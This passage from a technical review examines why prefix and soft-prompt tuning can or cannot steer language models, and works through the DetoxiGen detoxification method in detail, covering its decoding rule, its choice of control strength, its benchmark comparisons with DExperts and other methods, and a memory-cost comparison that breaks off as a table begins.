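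A deeper model could also combine skills. With ten prefix vectors per layer, a 40-layer version learned to sort upwards and then add one, which it had never done in pretraining, with 93% accuracy. But its accuracy was only 1% when it had to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs. Counting needed attention patterns that the model had not learned from any of its four pretraining tasks. A shortage of trainable parameters cannot fully explain this failure, because in a four-layer model LoRA reached 92% on counting while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters stayed at 0%.

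Wang, Chen and colleagues dispute this account of why prefixes fail. They found that prefix-tuning had substantially changed attention in the last layer of Llama-2 7B Chat. Like the other group, they compared relative attention among the words, which they calculated by removing the prefix positions and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one. The change they found is therefore not just the drop in total attention to the words that any prefix causes.

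What differs is depth. The proof that relative attention stays fixed holds for a layer whose input the prefix has not yet altered, which in practice is the first. That layer passes on a changed output, t′_i, and the next layer computes its queries and keys from it. Petrov and colleagues work this out themselves. If μ is the push from a one-vector prefix and H combines the next layer's query and key matrices, the new score before the exponential contains these terms, up to a constant factor:

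α_i α_j μᵀHμ + α_j (1 − α_i) t_iᵀHμ + α_i (1 − α_j) μᵀHt_j + (1 − α_i)(1 − α_j) t_iᵀHt_j

where α_i is the prefix's share of attention at position i in the first layer. The last term is the original score, scaled down. The third can raise attention to every word of a certain kind, for instance to insults, whichever word is doing the attending. So a prefix does change relative attention from the second layer on. It cannot change H, however, and H determines which pairs of words attract each other. Fine-tuning can.

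The mathematical results are therefore compatible. Before Llama-2's 32nd layer, there are 31 layers that could turn a small change into a different attention pattern. The disagreement is about why prefixes do badly on large models, and neither side has settled it. Petrov and colleagues rely mostly on toy models and leave open how far the limits they identify apply to large ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues show attention maps for only one example from each of two datasets.

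They also compared the internal representations of Qwen2.5 3B with and without adaptation, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. LoRA scored 0.998, and prefixes of 16, 32 and 64 vectors scored 0.880, 0.824 and 0.796. This confirms that prefixes disturb a deep model more than LoRA does, but not that the disturbance is useful. An untrained prefix would also take attention away from the text, and the comparison did not include one.

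### Universal in theory, stuck on two examples

Theorems about prompt tuning seem to conflict. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* that, for any error tolerance, there is a transformer that can approximate any function in a very broad class when given a suitable soft prompt. The class contains every sequence-to-sequence function whose output changes at a limited rate as the input changes. Taken alone, this result could suggest that freezing the weights doesn't limit what a soft prompt can do.

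The proof shows why that reading is wrong. It divides the possible inputs and outputs into a fine grid, which leaves a huge but finite number of functions, and numbers them. It then constructs a transformer that contains all of them and uses the soft prompt as an index to select which one to run. Every function the prompt can select is therefore already in the weights. Yu and colleagues list several later universality results, which also rely on specially designed transformers. There is no reason to expect a model pretrained on web text to contain all these functions.

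Ordinary models can produce more distinct outputs in response to virtual tokens than to the tokens in their vocabulary. LLaMA 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and feeding it each one in turn produces 24,426 different completions. By varying a single virtual token, Petrov and colleagues found 46,812 different ten-token completions without searching exhaustively. But this wider range of outputs does not mean that a soft prompt can make the model produce the right one for every input.

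For a given single-layer transformer, under mild conditions on its weights, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues construct a dataset of two examples that no soft prompt of any length can fit. Both inputs end in the same token x_0, but they require different outputs at that position. In the attention formula, the query comes from x_0, so the query and the prompt's contribution b are the same in both examples, and only the prompt's share a can differ. The prompt can therefore only pull both outputs towards the same point, by different amounts, and some pairs of targets cannot both be reached this way. In their experiment, the error stopped falling once the prompt passed a certain length, while LoRA on the layer's feed-forward part brought it almost to zero.

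This result matters less for a deep language model. After one layer, the vector for x_0 already contains information about the words before it, so the queries in later layers differ between the examples. The paper has a theorem for many layers, but it assumes that no layer amplifies differences between its inputs, and it limits the size of the prompt vectors. When Wang, Chauhan and colleagues trained a prompt for LLaMA 7B, the size of its vectors kept growing until the loss levelled off. The paper also requires exact output vectors, whereas a toxicity expert only has to make abusive words more likely.

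They also prove that memorising some datasets of n examples takes at least n virtual tokens, or about n·d parameters for vectors of length d. LoRA can do it with a parameter count of the same order. Because the first figure is a minimum and the second is a sufficient amount, the theorem alone does not show that LoRA needs fewer parameters. It does give reason not to expect a 100-token prompt to memorise 160,000 comments, but that is no disadvantage for a style expert.

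### One coin or two

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test of what a prompt can select. They trained small networks to predict coin flips, where the best possible prediction can be calculated exactly. Each training sequence had 100 flips from one coin, whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best predictor starts by giving heads a probability of 1/2 and updates after each flip. After h heads in n flips, the probability is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The pretrained networks learned to approximate this predictor.

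The researchers then froze the networks and trained a prompt for a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. With a soft prompt of six vectors, a one-layer transformer predicted this coin as well as possible. None of the 64 possible sequences of six real flips worked as well. For example, one head and five tails gives a prediction of 2/8, or 25%, and leaves so much doubt about the coin that the next few flips shift the estimate. The soft prompt put the network into a state that no short run of real flips could produce, as if it had already seen far more evidence.

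The other target was a mixture in which each sequence was equally likely to come from a coin with a 20% chance of heads or one with an 80% chance. Soft prompts improved on the untuned network, but no prompt reached the best possible performance, even though this target seems close to the first and both coins occurred in pretraining. Lengthening the soft prompt from 6 to 25 vectors did not close the gap. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both closed it on the transformer.

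For example, if 20 flips give 12 heads, someone who knows that only the two coins exist can be almost certain that this is the 80% coin. Each head in excess of the tails multiplies the odds in its favor by four, so four extra heads give odds of 256 to 1 and a prediction of almost 80% for the next flip. The pretrained rule gives 13/22, about 59%. Matching the mixture requires a belief with two peaks, at 20% and 80%, and nothing in between. But a prompt acts like evidence, and evidence about a coin that could have any bias always leaves a belief with a single peak. More flips can only narrow or move that peak.

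This argument covers only prompts made of real flips. A soft prompt is a kind of input that was absent from pretraining, and it could in theory reprogram the network in some other way. Genewein and colleagues found hints of this in a transformer with random, untrained weights. A soft prompt got close to the best predictions for uniformly random coins and did quite well on the two-coin mixture, though performance fell off quickly beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. With the pretrained network, the limit from the theory still held in practice.

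In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a learned prefix on a randomly initialised GPT-2 did barely better than always guessing the most common class, while the same technique worked well on the pretrained model. A random network may have enough structure to count heads in a series of coin flips, but not enough to analyse a sentence.

### Is the unwanted style already in the backbone?

For toxicity experts, these results suggest that a soft prompt should work well for a style the backbone learned in pretraining, because the prompt only has to select that style, and badly for a style absent from the pretraining data. None of the papers tests this directly.

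Toxicity is one of the easier cases. GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit, and Gehman and colleagues rated about 4% of a sample of its training documents as toxic. Wingate and colleagues got GPT-2 to write abuse without further training, just by placing an abusive passage in front of the text. DetoxiGen's prompt therefore has existing behavior to select. A coded insult that spread after the backbone's training ended is a harder case. The prompt might still get the model to build it from familiar parts, as the sorting model did when it learned to sort and add one, but the model has no stored pattern for it.

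The two-coin result also suggests that a soft-prompted expert may not adapt well to different kinds of toxicity. Toxic comments include slurs, threats, sexual remarks and plain rudeness, and an expert should adjust to whichever kind a text is drifting towards. If a soft prompt can only narrow the backbone's prior to one peak, the expert could settle on an average of these kinds instead. The analogy may be too strict, though, because the coin argument depends on a single-peaked prior, and a language model's prior over text surely has many peaks. The model's web training data also included comment sections with all these kinds of abuse, so the whole mixture may count as one familiar source.

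If a soft prompt mainly selects behavior the backbone has already learned, removing toxic text from pretraining should make the backbone write less abuse but also leave the prompt less toxic behavior to select. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide indirect support in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model, on different proportions of clean and toxic text. More toxic data made the models more toxic by default, but it also made toxicity easier to separate from the models' other internal features and easier to remove by adjusting activations during generation. After that adjustment, models with some toxic data in pretraining offered a better balance between low toxicity and general ability.

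This fits the inference but doesn't prove it, because the experiment adjusted activations and did not train a soft prompt or subtract an expert's predictions. Training the same soft prompt on each of these models and comparing the loss on held-out abusive comments would test the inference directly. Until someone does this, it is unclear whether DetoxiGen's results carry over to a backbone trained on heavily filtered data.

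Safety training after pretraining, unlike filtering, may only hide unwanted behaviour. Petrov and colleagues point out that if prompts can only elicit what a model has already learned, then any unwanted behaviour that adversarial prompts elicit must still be in the model after safety training. If so, a model that normally refuses to write abuse could still serve as the backbone for a toxicity expert.

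### What freezing protects

Because a soft prompt cannot change the model's weights, it leaves intact the general abilities that full fine-tuning on a narrow corpus can overwrite, so they remain available for the next use. Lester and colleagues took their domain-shift results, such as the clear advantage on textbook questions, as evidence that freezing the weights also reduces overfitting.

In a second comparison, on paraphrase detection, prompt tuning scored 3.2 points higher than full fine-tuning when both were trained on question pairs from the website Quora and tested on sentence pairs from news articles. The two methods scored about the same in the opposite direction, from news to Quora. Freezing the weights thus seems to help in some shifts and do little harm in the rest. A plausible reason is that prompt tuning has to rely on the model's general knowledge of language, whereas fine-tuning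 can replace some of it with shortcuts that work only on the training set.

For a toxicity expert, the domain shift is from the comments it is trained on to whatever text the generator is writing. An expert that has kept the backbone's knowledge may still pick up the topics and tone of comments, but its predictions about grammar and facts should match the generator's, so subtracting the expert's predictions should not change the generator's grammar or facts. Lester and colleagues tested question answering and classification, so extending their finding to open-ended abusive text is again an inference.

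## Subtracting the toxicity expert at each decoding step

DetoxiGen runs the backbone twice for every new token. One pass reads the text so far and returns the generator's next-token distribution, P_gen. The other reads the same text with the 100 virtual tokens in front and returns the expert's distribution, P_exp. The program then shifts the generator's probabilities away from the expert's and draws a token from the result. In outline:

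```
repeat for each new token:
    p_gen ← softmax(backbone(text))
    p_exp ← softmax(backbone([P ; text]))
    V     ← smallest set of tokens whose p_gen adds up to at least 0.9
    for each v in V:
        q(v) ← p_gen(v) + α · (p_gen(v) − p_exp(v))
        q(v) ← 0 if q(v) < 0, and 1 if q(v) > 1
    draw the next token from q / Σ q
    append it to text
```

Niu and colleagues modified the PEFT library to insert the virtual tokens only at the first decoding step. Later steps reuse the tokens' attention keys and values from the KV cache, where the backbone stores those of earlier positions.

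As in DExperts, the expert can only reorder or remove the generator's own candidates, the tokens in V. This limits how much abuse it can prevent. If the generator gives a single token a probability above 0.9, that token is the only candidate, and the program picks it however high a probability the expert gives it. The second half of a slur may be such a token once the text contains the first half, so the expert has to prevent the slur earlier, while there are still alternatives.

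The subtraction can produce values below 0 or above 1, so the program clips them to that range and then divides by their total so that the candidates' probabilities sum to one. Niu and colleagues describe the division as taking logarithms and applying softmax, which is equivalent. At α = 5, the value they chose, at least one candidate always has a positive value after clipping. This is because the candidates hold at least 0.9 of the generator's probability and at most all of the expert's, so their values before clipping add up to at least 6 × 0.9 − 5 × 1 = 0.4.

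The effect of α is easier to see in terms of the ratio r(v) = P_exp(v) / P_gen(v). Apart from the cap at 1, the rule is

P(v) ∝ P_gen(v) · max(0, 1 + α − α·r(v))

A token keeps its weight when the expert and the generator give it the same probability (r = 1). The weight reaches zero at r = (1 + α)/α, which is 1.2 when α = 5. At that setting, the program removes any token that is at least 1.2 times as likely under the expert as under the generator.

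A margin of 20% is narrow. If commenters use "you" twice as often as other writers, as in the earlier example, the expert may give the word a ratio near 2 in many harmless sentences, and DetoxiGen would then remove it from the candidates there. A random error of 20% in the expert's prediction for a token is also enough to remove that token.

### A worked example

Suppose four candidates survive truncation and, for simplicity, their probabilities add up to one in both distributions. The table shows the result of applying DetoxiGen's rule to them at α = 5. The last column uses the anti-expert-only version of DExperts, which at its setting of α = 2 multiplies each generator probability by r⁻² and then rescales.

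| Token | P_gen | P_exp | r | Before clipping | After clipping | DetoxiGen | DExperts, anti-expert only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.48 | 4.80 | −1.8 | 0 | 0 | under 0.01 |

Both rules nearly or completely eliminate D, which the expert strongly favours. They differ more on the harmless tokens, where DetoxiGen leaves both A and B a substantial chance of being chosen, while the logit rule picks A almost nine times out of ten. DetoxiGen is also sensitive near the cutoff. The expert gives C a probability only 10% higher than the generator does, but DetoxiGen cuts C's probability from 0.20 to 0.05.

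Niu and colleagues introduce the cap at 1 to keep the probabilities valid, but dividing by the total would do that anyway. The cap also changes the tokens' relative probabilities. Without it, A would end up at 0.68 and B at 0.29. With a larger α, more of the surviving tokens reach the cap and become equally likely. At α = 9, A and B would each have a probability of about 0.50, even though the generator gave A a higher probability.

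The two rules also differ on tokens to which the expert assigns very low probability. The next table shows the multiplier each rule applies to the generator's probability before rescaling, again leaving out the cap.

| r = P_exp / P_gen | DetoxiGen, α = 5 | DExperts, anti-expert only, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 5.9 | 1,600 |
| 0.25 | 4.75 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
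| 1.2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

DetoxiGen's multiplier never exceeds 6, but the logit rule's multiplier has no upper limit. Suppose the generator assigns the word "whereas" a probability of 0.02 and the expert assigns it 0.0005, because angry commenters seldom write it. Suppose both assign another word 0.60. If the choice is between these two words, "whereas" is sampled 3% of the time with the generator alone, 16% with DetoxiGen and 98% with the logit rule.

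This probably explains much of the poor fluency of DExperts without its non-toxic expert. That expert would also assign "whereas" a low probability, which would cancel most of the effect. Niu and colleagues report that subtracting probabilities worked better than subtracting logits in their initial experiments, but they give no figures.

However, DetoxiGen can narrow the choice even when nothing suggests that a candidate is toxic. If the expert did not distinguish between the four candidates and gave each a probability of 0.25, the rule would still remove C and D. The same happens to the generator's less likely candidates whenever the expert spreads its probability more evenly than the generator does.

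### Choosing the control strength

Niu and colleagues tried every whole number from 1 to 9 for α on 1,000 held-out prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows some of their results, with the unmodified models in the first row and the removal cutoff added. Each cell gives average maximum toxicity, toxicity probability and perplexity.

| α | Cutoff for r | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
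| none | – | 0.499 / 0.400 / 25.05 | 0.370 / 0.285 / 19.65 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.311 / 0.172 / 22.47 | 0.290 / 0.160 / 19.88 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.284 / 0.145 / 23.54 | 0.265 / 0.127 / 20.61 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.276 / 0.146 / 24.66 | 0.252 / 0.108 / 21.20 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.258 / 0.115 / 26.65 | 0.241 / 0.104 / 22.31 |
| 7 | 1.14 | 0.256 / 0.121 / 28.19 | 0.241 / 0.106 / 23.13 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 0.258 / 0.108 / 29.59 | 0.233 / 0.097 / 23.88 |

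Perplexity rises with every increase in α, while toxicity levels off. Niu and colleagues put the turning point at α = 5 for both models and used that value everywhere else.

Setting α = 1 achieves most of the reduction in average maximum toxicity that α = 5 does: 78% for GPT-2 Large and 62% for Llama-2 7B. Differences between the higher settings are hard to distinguish from noise, because a toxicity probability near 0.12 measured on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.01.

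Niu and colleagues interpret the rising perplexity as a steady loss of quality. But for GPT-2 Large, perplexity starts at 22.47, below the unmodified model's 25.05, and passes that level only at α = 4. The steered model is unlikely to write better English than the original. The subtraction more likely removes some of the generator's less probable candidates, which makes the text more predictable and lowers perplexity. Because this can offset the increase from lost quality, a perplexity close to the unmodified model's does not show that the text has changed little.

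### DetoxiGen against the older methods

The main test used 10,000 non-toxic prompts. The next table shows its results, plus those for two versions of DExperts that Liu and colleagues reported but Niu and colleagues left out. Every method except the one in the last row steers or retrains GPT-2 Large.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
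| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only (left out) | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, small experts (left out) | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 |
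| DetoxiGen, GPT-2 Large | 0.254 | 0.115 | 27.54 | 0.86 |
| DetoxiGen, Llama-2 7B | 0.236 | 0.103 | 26.55 | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues ran PPLM on only 1,000 of the prompts because it is slow. "Non-toxic expert alone" means generating directly from the model they fine-tuned on 1.4 million harmless comments. That training lowered toxicity only a little, much less than subtracting a model trained on toxic comments did.

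If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.520 would correspond to one toxic continuation in 35, DetoxiGen's 0.115 to one in 205, and the result for DExperts with large experts to one in 183. DetoxiGen clearly reduces toxicity as measured by Perspective, but the evidence is weaker for Niu and colleagues' claim that it beats earlier methods by a large margin.

The margin over DExperts with small experts is 0.003 on toxicity probability, which is less than the sampling error. The margin is larger on both average maximum toxicity and perplexity.

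The older methods' scores date from 2021, and Perspective changed in the meantime. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's outputs with a newer version, its average maximum toxicity fell by 0.096. Such a change could produce DetoxiGen's 0.060 lead over DExperts with large experts even if the two methods were equally good.

The DetoxiGen results suggest that this happened. In the main table, unmodified GPT-2 Large has its 2021 toxicity probability of 0.520. On the 1,000 validation prompts, which Niu and colleagues scored themselves, the same model has a probability of 0.400. Random samples of this size would rarely differ by 0.12 by chance. The validation prompts could have been milder for a reason other than chance, but a more lenient version of Perspective is the more likely explanation.

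A rough correction is to compare each method with an unmodified model from the same round of scoring:

| Method | Reduction in average maximum toxicity | Reduction in toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts, large experts | 40% (0.527 to 0.314) | 75% (0.520 to 0.128) |
| DetoxiGen, GPT-2 Large | 49% (0.499 to 0.254) | 71% (0.400 to 0.115) |

On this basis, DetoxiGen does better on one measure and worse on the other. Percentage reductions may differ between versions of a classifier, so the table does not prove that the methods are equal, but it does make any claim of a large margin hard to defend. A proper comparison would generate text with both methods and score all of it at the same time, either with Perspective before it closes or with another classifier.

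DetoxiGen's reported figures are also inconsistent. With GPT-2 Large on the 10,000 test prompts, its toxicity scores are 0.254 and 0.115, and its perplexity is 27.54. The same three numbers appear in the tables on model sizes, which Niu and colleagues say they computed on the 1,000 validation prompts. Two separate samples would almost never match to the last digit on three measures, so one set of numbers was probably copied from the other. The α sweep also used the validation prompts and α = 5, but it reports 0.258 instead of 0.254 and a perplexity of 26.65 instead of 27.54. These differences are small, but if the test result comes from only 1,000 prompts, its lead of 0.013 in toxicity probability over DExperts with large experts is only slightly more than one standard error.

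Niu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scores may miss some kinds of toxicity and that they did not run a human evaluation. Human raters might find a smaller advantage than the Perspective scores indicate, as they did with DExperts.

### Prompt tuning or the decoding rule

Among methods that use full fine-tuning, DExperts with only an anti-expert is the closest to DetoxiGen, with the same backbone and the same toxic comments. DetoxiGen has lower average maximum toxicity (0.254 against 0.352) and about half the perplexity (27.54 against 52.02). These results don't necessarily mean that a soft prompt makes a better anti-expert than full fine-tuning does.

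The comparison cannot support this, because the two systems also use different decoding rules and values of α, and Perspective had probably changed between the two tests. The decoding rule alone could explain much of the perplexity gap, since only the logit rule can multiply a token's weight by hundreds or thousands.

Separating these causes would require testing a soft-prompt anti-expert and a fully fine-tuned one with each of the two decoding rules, which makes four systems. Each system would need its own sweep of α, because α = 5 does not have the same effect in both formulas. Niu and colleagues ran only one of the four at full scale. They list among their open questions how well the method works with other parameter-efficient ways of training the expert.

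The training method and the decoding rule may also interact. Full fine-tuning can move a model further from its backbone than a soft prompt can, which would produce more extreme ratios between P_exp and P_gen. DetoxiGen's bounded multiplier would limit the damage from very low ratios, while the logit rule would amplify it. If so, a fully fine-tuned expert might do just as well as a soft prompt under DetoxiGen's rule, and a soft prompt might make the logit rule more usable. DetoxiGen's results do show that an expert with so few trained parameters is good enough for this kind of steering, which matters more to anyone who wants to train an expert with few resources.

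### Pairing models of different sizes

In DetoxiGen, the expert and the generator can use different backbones. A small expert could steer a large generator to save time, or one expert could serve several generators that share a vocabulary. Niu and colleagues tested every combination of expert and generator across four GPT-2 sizes. Each cell in the next table gives average maximum toxicity, then perplexity, on the validation prompts.

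| Generator | No expert | Small expert | Medium expert | Large expert | XL expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.511 / 49.9 | 0.264 / 60.5 | 0.306 / 76.8 | 0.318 / 82.9 | 0.330 / 91.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.514 / 36.9 | 0.338 / 38.4 | 0.280 / 39.7 | 0.313 / 51.0 | 0.331 / 58.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.499 / 25.1 | 0.340 / 25.8 | 0.322 / 27.6 | 0.254 / 27.5 | 0.314 / 37.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.508 / 18.2 | 0.352 / 18.5 | 0.339 / 18.8 | 0.313 / 19.8 | 0.278 / 19.8 |

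They did the same for Llama-2:

| Generator | No expert | 7B expert | 13B expert | 70B expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.370 / 19.7 | 0.241 / 22.9 | 0.268 / 23.1 | 0.287 / 22.4 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.371 / 21.7 | 0.285 / 28.4 | 0.248 / 25.5 | 0.295 / 26.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.371 / 22.4 | 0.295 / 29.7 | 0.293 / 28.7 | 0.277 / 26.6 |

For all seven generators, average maximum toxicity was lowest when the expert used the same backbone. Niu and colleagues suggest that distributions from the same weights are more compatible. The ratio in the decoding rule gives this idea a more exact form. Write P_own for the predictions of the expert's backbone without its soft prompt. Then

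log(P_exp / P_gen) = log(P_exp / P_own) + log(P_own / P_gen)

The first term on the right is the effect of the soft prompt. The second is the difference between the two backbones, which is zero when they are the same and otherwise includes every difference in their predictions about grammar, facts and topic. At a cutoff of 1.2, many of those differences are large enough to remove a harmless token, or to keep a toxic one that the soft prompt alone would have removed. For a soft prompt, sharing one backbone therefore uses the least memory and is also the most effective at reducing toxicity.

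In Niu and colleagues' tables, same-backbone pairs had the best perplexity for only three of the seven generators: GPT-2 Small, Llama-2 13B and Llama-2 70B. They write that this held for every generator, but GPT-2 XL had slightly higher perplexity with its own expert than with any of the smaller ones.

Niu and colleagues also conclude that larger models capture toxic text better, because when two models differ in size, toxicity is usually lower if the smaller one is the generator and the larger one is the expert. But this arrangement also makes the text less fluent, because subtracting a stronger model's predictions removes much of what that model has learned about good continuations. GPT-2 Small's perplexity rose from 49.9 without steering to 91.0 with an XL expert, though this increase exaggerates the loss of fluency because perplexity was also measured with GPT-2 XL.

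The toxicity score fell least for the largest model. When each model used an expert built on itself, the score fell from 0.370 to 0.241 for Llama-2 7B (35%), from 0.371 to 0.248 for Llama-2 13B (33%), and from 0.371 to 0.277 for Llama-2 70B (25%). The 70B model's toxicity probability fell from 0.276 to 0.157, the same level it reached with an expert built on the 7B model.

Wingate and colleagues also found weaker steering in larger GPT-2 models. DetoxiGen shows no clear trend within that family, with reductions of 45% to 49% across the four sizes. The 70B result is a single case, and the settings could explain it. Niu and colleagues selected α on GPT-2 Large and Llama-2 7B and never adjusted it for the larger models. They also kept 100 virtual tokens and the same learning rate throughout, so the 70B prompt may have been poorly trained. A sweep of α and learning rate on the 70B model would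 show whether the settings or the model's size caused the result.

### Later comparisons and over-suppression

Later studies have not tested DetoxiGen directly, but they have reported more on the weaknesses of contrastive decoding. *UNIDETOX* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) compares the anti-expert-only form of DExperts with several other methods. It mentions DetoxiGen as a lighter variant but does not test it.

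Their own method uses contrastive decoding only once, to produce training text. They fine-tune GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech and then sample text that the original model rates as much likelier than the hateful one does. Other models, including ones with different vocabularies, then learn from this text by ordinary fine-tuning. A first-order approximation explains why this could work:

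log p_base(x) − log p_toxic(x) ≈ (θ_base − θ_toxic)ᵀ ∇ log p_base(x)

Here θ_base and θ_toxic are the weights of the two models. The gradient on the right is the direction in which training on the text x would move the original model's weights. Training on a text with a high score therefore moves them away from the toxic model's weights. After this training, generation does not need an expert.

Lu and colleagues had each model write 25 continuations for statements from ToxiGen and scored them with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. Their toxicity figures therefore can't be compared with DetoxiGen's. The table gives results for kinds of hate speech that also appeared in training, and its UniDetox rows use the higher of two learning rates. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

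| Model and method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-3 | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, unmodified | 0.58 | 8.56 | 0.45 | 41.7% |
| LM-Steer | 0.47 | 10.18 | 0.37 | 40.8% |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.45 | 9.91 | 0.41 | 39.7% |
| Task Arithmetic | 0.58 | 9.39 | 0.45 | 41.0% |
| UniDetox | 0.29 | 7.70 | 0.27 | 36.3% |
| Falcon-7B, unmodified | 0.60 | 10.69 | 0.46 | 39.3% |
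| LM-Steer | 0.37 | 29.05 | 0.34 | 34.8% |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.30 | 28.71 | 0.39 | 37.9% |
| Task Arithmetic | 0.52 | 32.71 | 0.46 | 29.9% |
| UniDetox | 0.33 | 7.85 | 0.25 | 34.0% |

LM-Steer changes the model's word embeddings with a matrix learned from toxic text. Task Arithmetic subtracts the weight changes that toxic fine-tuning produced. Lu and colleagues write that UniDetox detoxified all of these models best, but DExperts was slightly less toxic on Falcon-7B. UniDetox had far lower perplexity there, but its output was also much less varied, which lowers perplexity by itself.

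The DExperts results depended on how Lu and colleagues set the control strength. They allowed each rival method a perplexity at most 10% above the higher of UniDetox's two results for that model. For Llama-2 7B, the limit was about 9.9, which DExperts reached. For Falcon-7B, it was about 35, because UniDetox with the lower learning rate had a perplexity of 31.61. DExperts could therefore steer Falcon much more strongly, which alone may explain why it seems so much more effective there.

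Their clearest finding about the logit rule is that models react very differently to the same strength. At a strength of 1.8, DExperts raised the perplexity of GPT-2 XL from 17.28 to 69.27, but that of OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, only from 17.30 to 25.92. A setting chosen on one model can therefore ruin the text of another. DetoxiGen's multiplier has an upper limit, so the finding does not transfer directly, but it is a reason to doubt that one value of α suits every backbone.

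As a control, Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary samples from GPT-2 XL, with no contrast against a toxic model. Falcon-7B's toxicity probability still fell from 0.60 to 0.46, while Llama-2 7B's hardly changed (0.58 to 0.57). So for some models, part of the apparent detoxification comes from retraining on any bland text.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, describe a different problem, over-suppression. They use a language model to rewrite hateful training text into harmless text with the same meaning, so that other models can train on the result. They report that ordinary contrastive decoding penalises too many informative tokens in this task and often produces incoherent text. Rewriting is more demanding than continuing a web sentence because the output has to preserve a particular meaning, and a fluent substitute doesn't help if the decoder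 removes the one word that carries that meaning.

Their alternative, soft contrastive decoding (SoCD), adjusts its strength at every step. It measures the distance δ between the two models' next-token distributions and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

The method adjusts only tokens that the toxic model rates higher than the base model does. It selects those with the largest gaps, up to a share α of the vocabulary within fixed limits. For each selected token, it subtracts α times the absolute value of the toxic model's logit from the base model's logit. All other logits stay the same, so tokens that the toxic model rates as unlikely get no boost. When the models agree, α is near zero and little changes.

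In this formula, the size of SoCD's penalty depends partly on an offset that has nothing to do with toxicity, because adding a constant to every logit changes their absolute values but not the probabilities. Using the gap in log-probabilities, which the method has already calculated, would avoid this problem.

Shao and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on the rewritten text. The unmodified model had a toxicity probability of 0.54 on ToxiGen, again scored with Detoxify. Fine-tuning on text rewritten by an instructed model lowered this to 0.48 without SoCD and 0.26 with it. The rewrites stayed about as close in meaning to the originals as before (a similarity score of 0.847 against 0.845), and perplexity hardly changed.

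This ablation shows that adding SoCD to a written instruction helps a good deal. It did not test ordinary contrastive decoding, so it cannot show whether SoCD suppresses less. The complete system, which also samples rewrites at several temperatures and picks the best, reached 0.18. But the model trained on its output had a Dist-3 of 0.22, less than half the unmodified model's 0.46. Shao and colleagues list this loss of variety among their limitations, along with the lack of a systematic human evaluation.

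They also varied the size of the rewriting model while keeping the toxic model at 0.5 billion weights. Contrastive decoding clearly helped a 3-billion-weight rewriter, but it had almost no effect on a 7-billion-weight one and slightly reduced quality. This resembles DetoxiGen's finding that experts work less well on generators of a very different size. But the larger rewriter's text was also less toxic with the instruction alone, which left less toxicity for contrastive decoding to remove.

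When the rewriter had 0.5 billion weights, the same size as the toxic model, contrastive decoding made the text worse. This seems to conflict with DetoxiGen, where equal sizes did best, but a difference in training could explain it. Shao and colleagues trained all the weights of their toxic model, so it was no longer the same model as the rewriter, whereas DetoxiGen's expert and generator differ only by a soft prompt.

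A cutoff of 1.2 is likely to remove some harmless words, though DetoxiGen's published scores show no obvious over-suppression. Its Dist-3 is 0.86, slightly above the unmodified model's 0.85, and perplexity rises only moderately, but both measures can miss the loss of harmless words. That loss could be measured by running the decoder along existing harmless text and counting how often it removes the word the writer used next. Repeating the count for each α would show how many more harmless words are lost with each further drop in toxicity.

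## Memory and compute compared with full fine-tuning

DetoxiGen's toxicity expert adds only 100 virtual tokens to the weights in GPU memory, which is why Niu and colleagues call DetoxiGen lightweight. But training the expert also takes memory and compute, as does running it at every word. Niu and colleagues report neither memory use nor running time, so any estimate must rely on arithmetic and on measurements of similar methods.

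The table below compares three ways of building a toxicity expert on Llama-2 7B, which has 6.74 billion weights in 32 layers and uses vectors of length 4,096. Each number takes two bytes in 16-bit form. LoRA adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, to a frozen weight matrix W, and the rank is the dimension B and A share. The table assumes rank 8 on the query and value matrices only. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes these as the original choice of matrices. The training text is a toxic comment of 63 tokens, about the average length in DExperts' data.

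All the figures are arithmetic from these dimensions, not measurements.

| Cost | Soft prompt, 100 virtual tokens | LoRA, rank 8 | Full fine-tuning |
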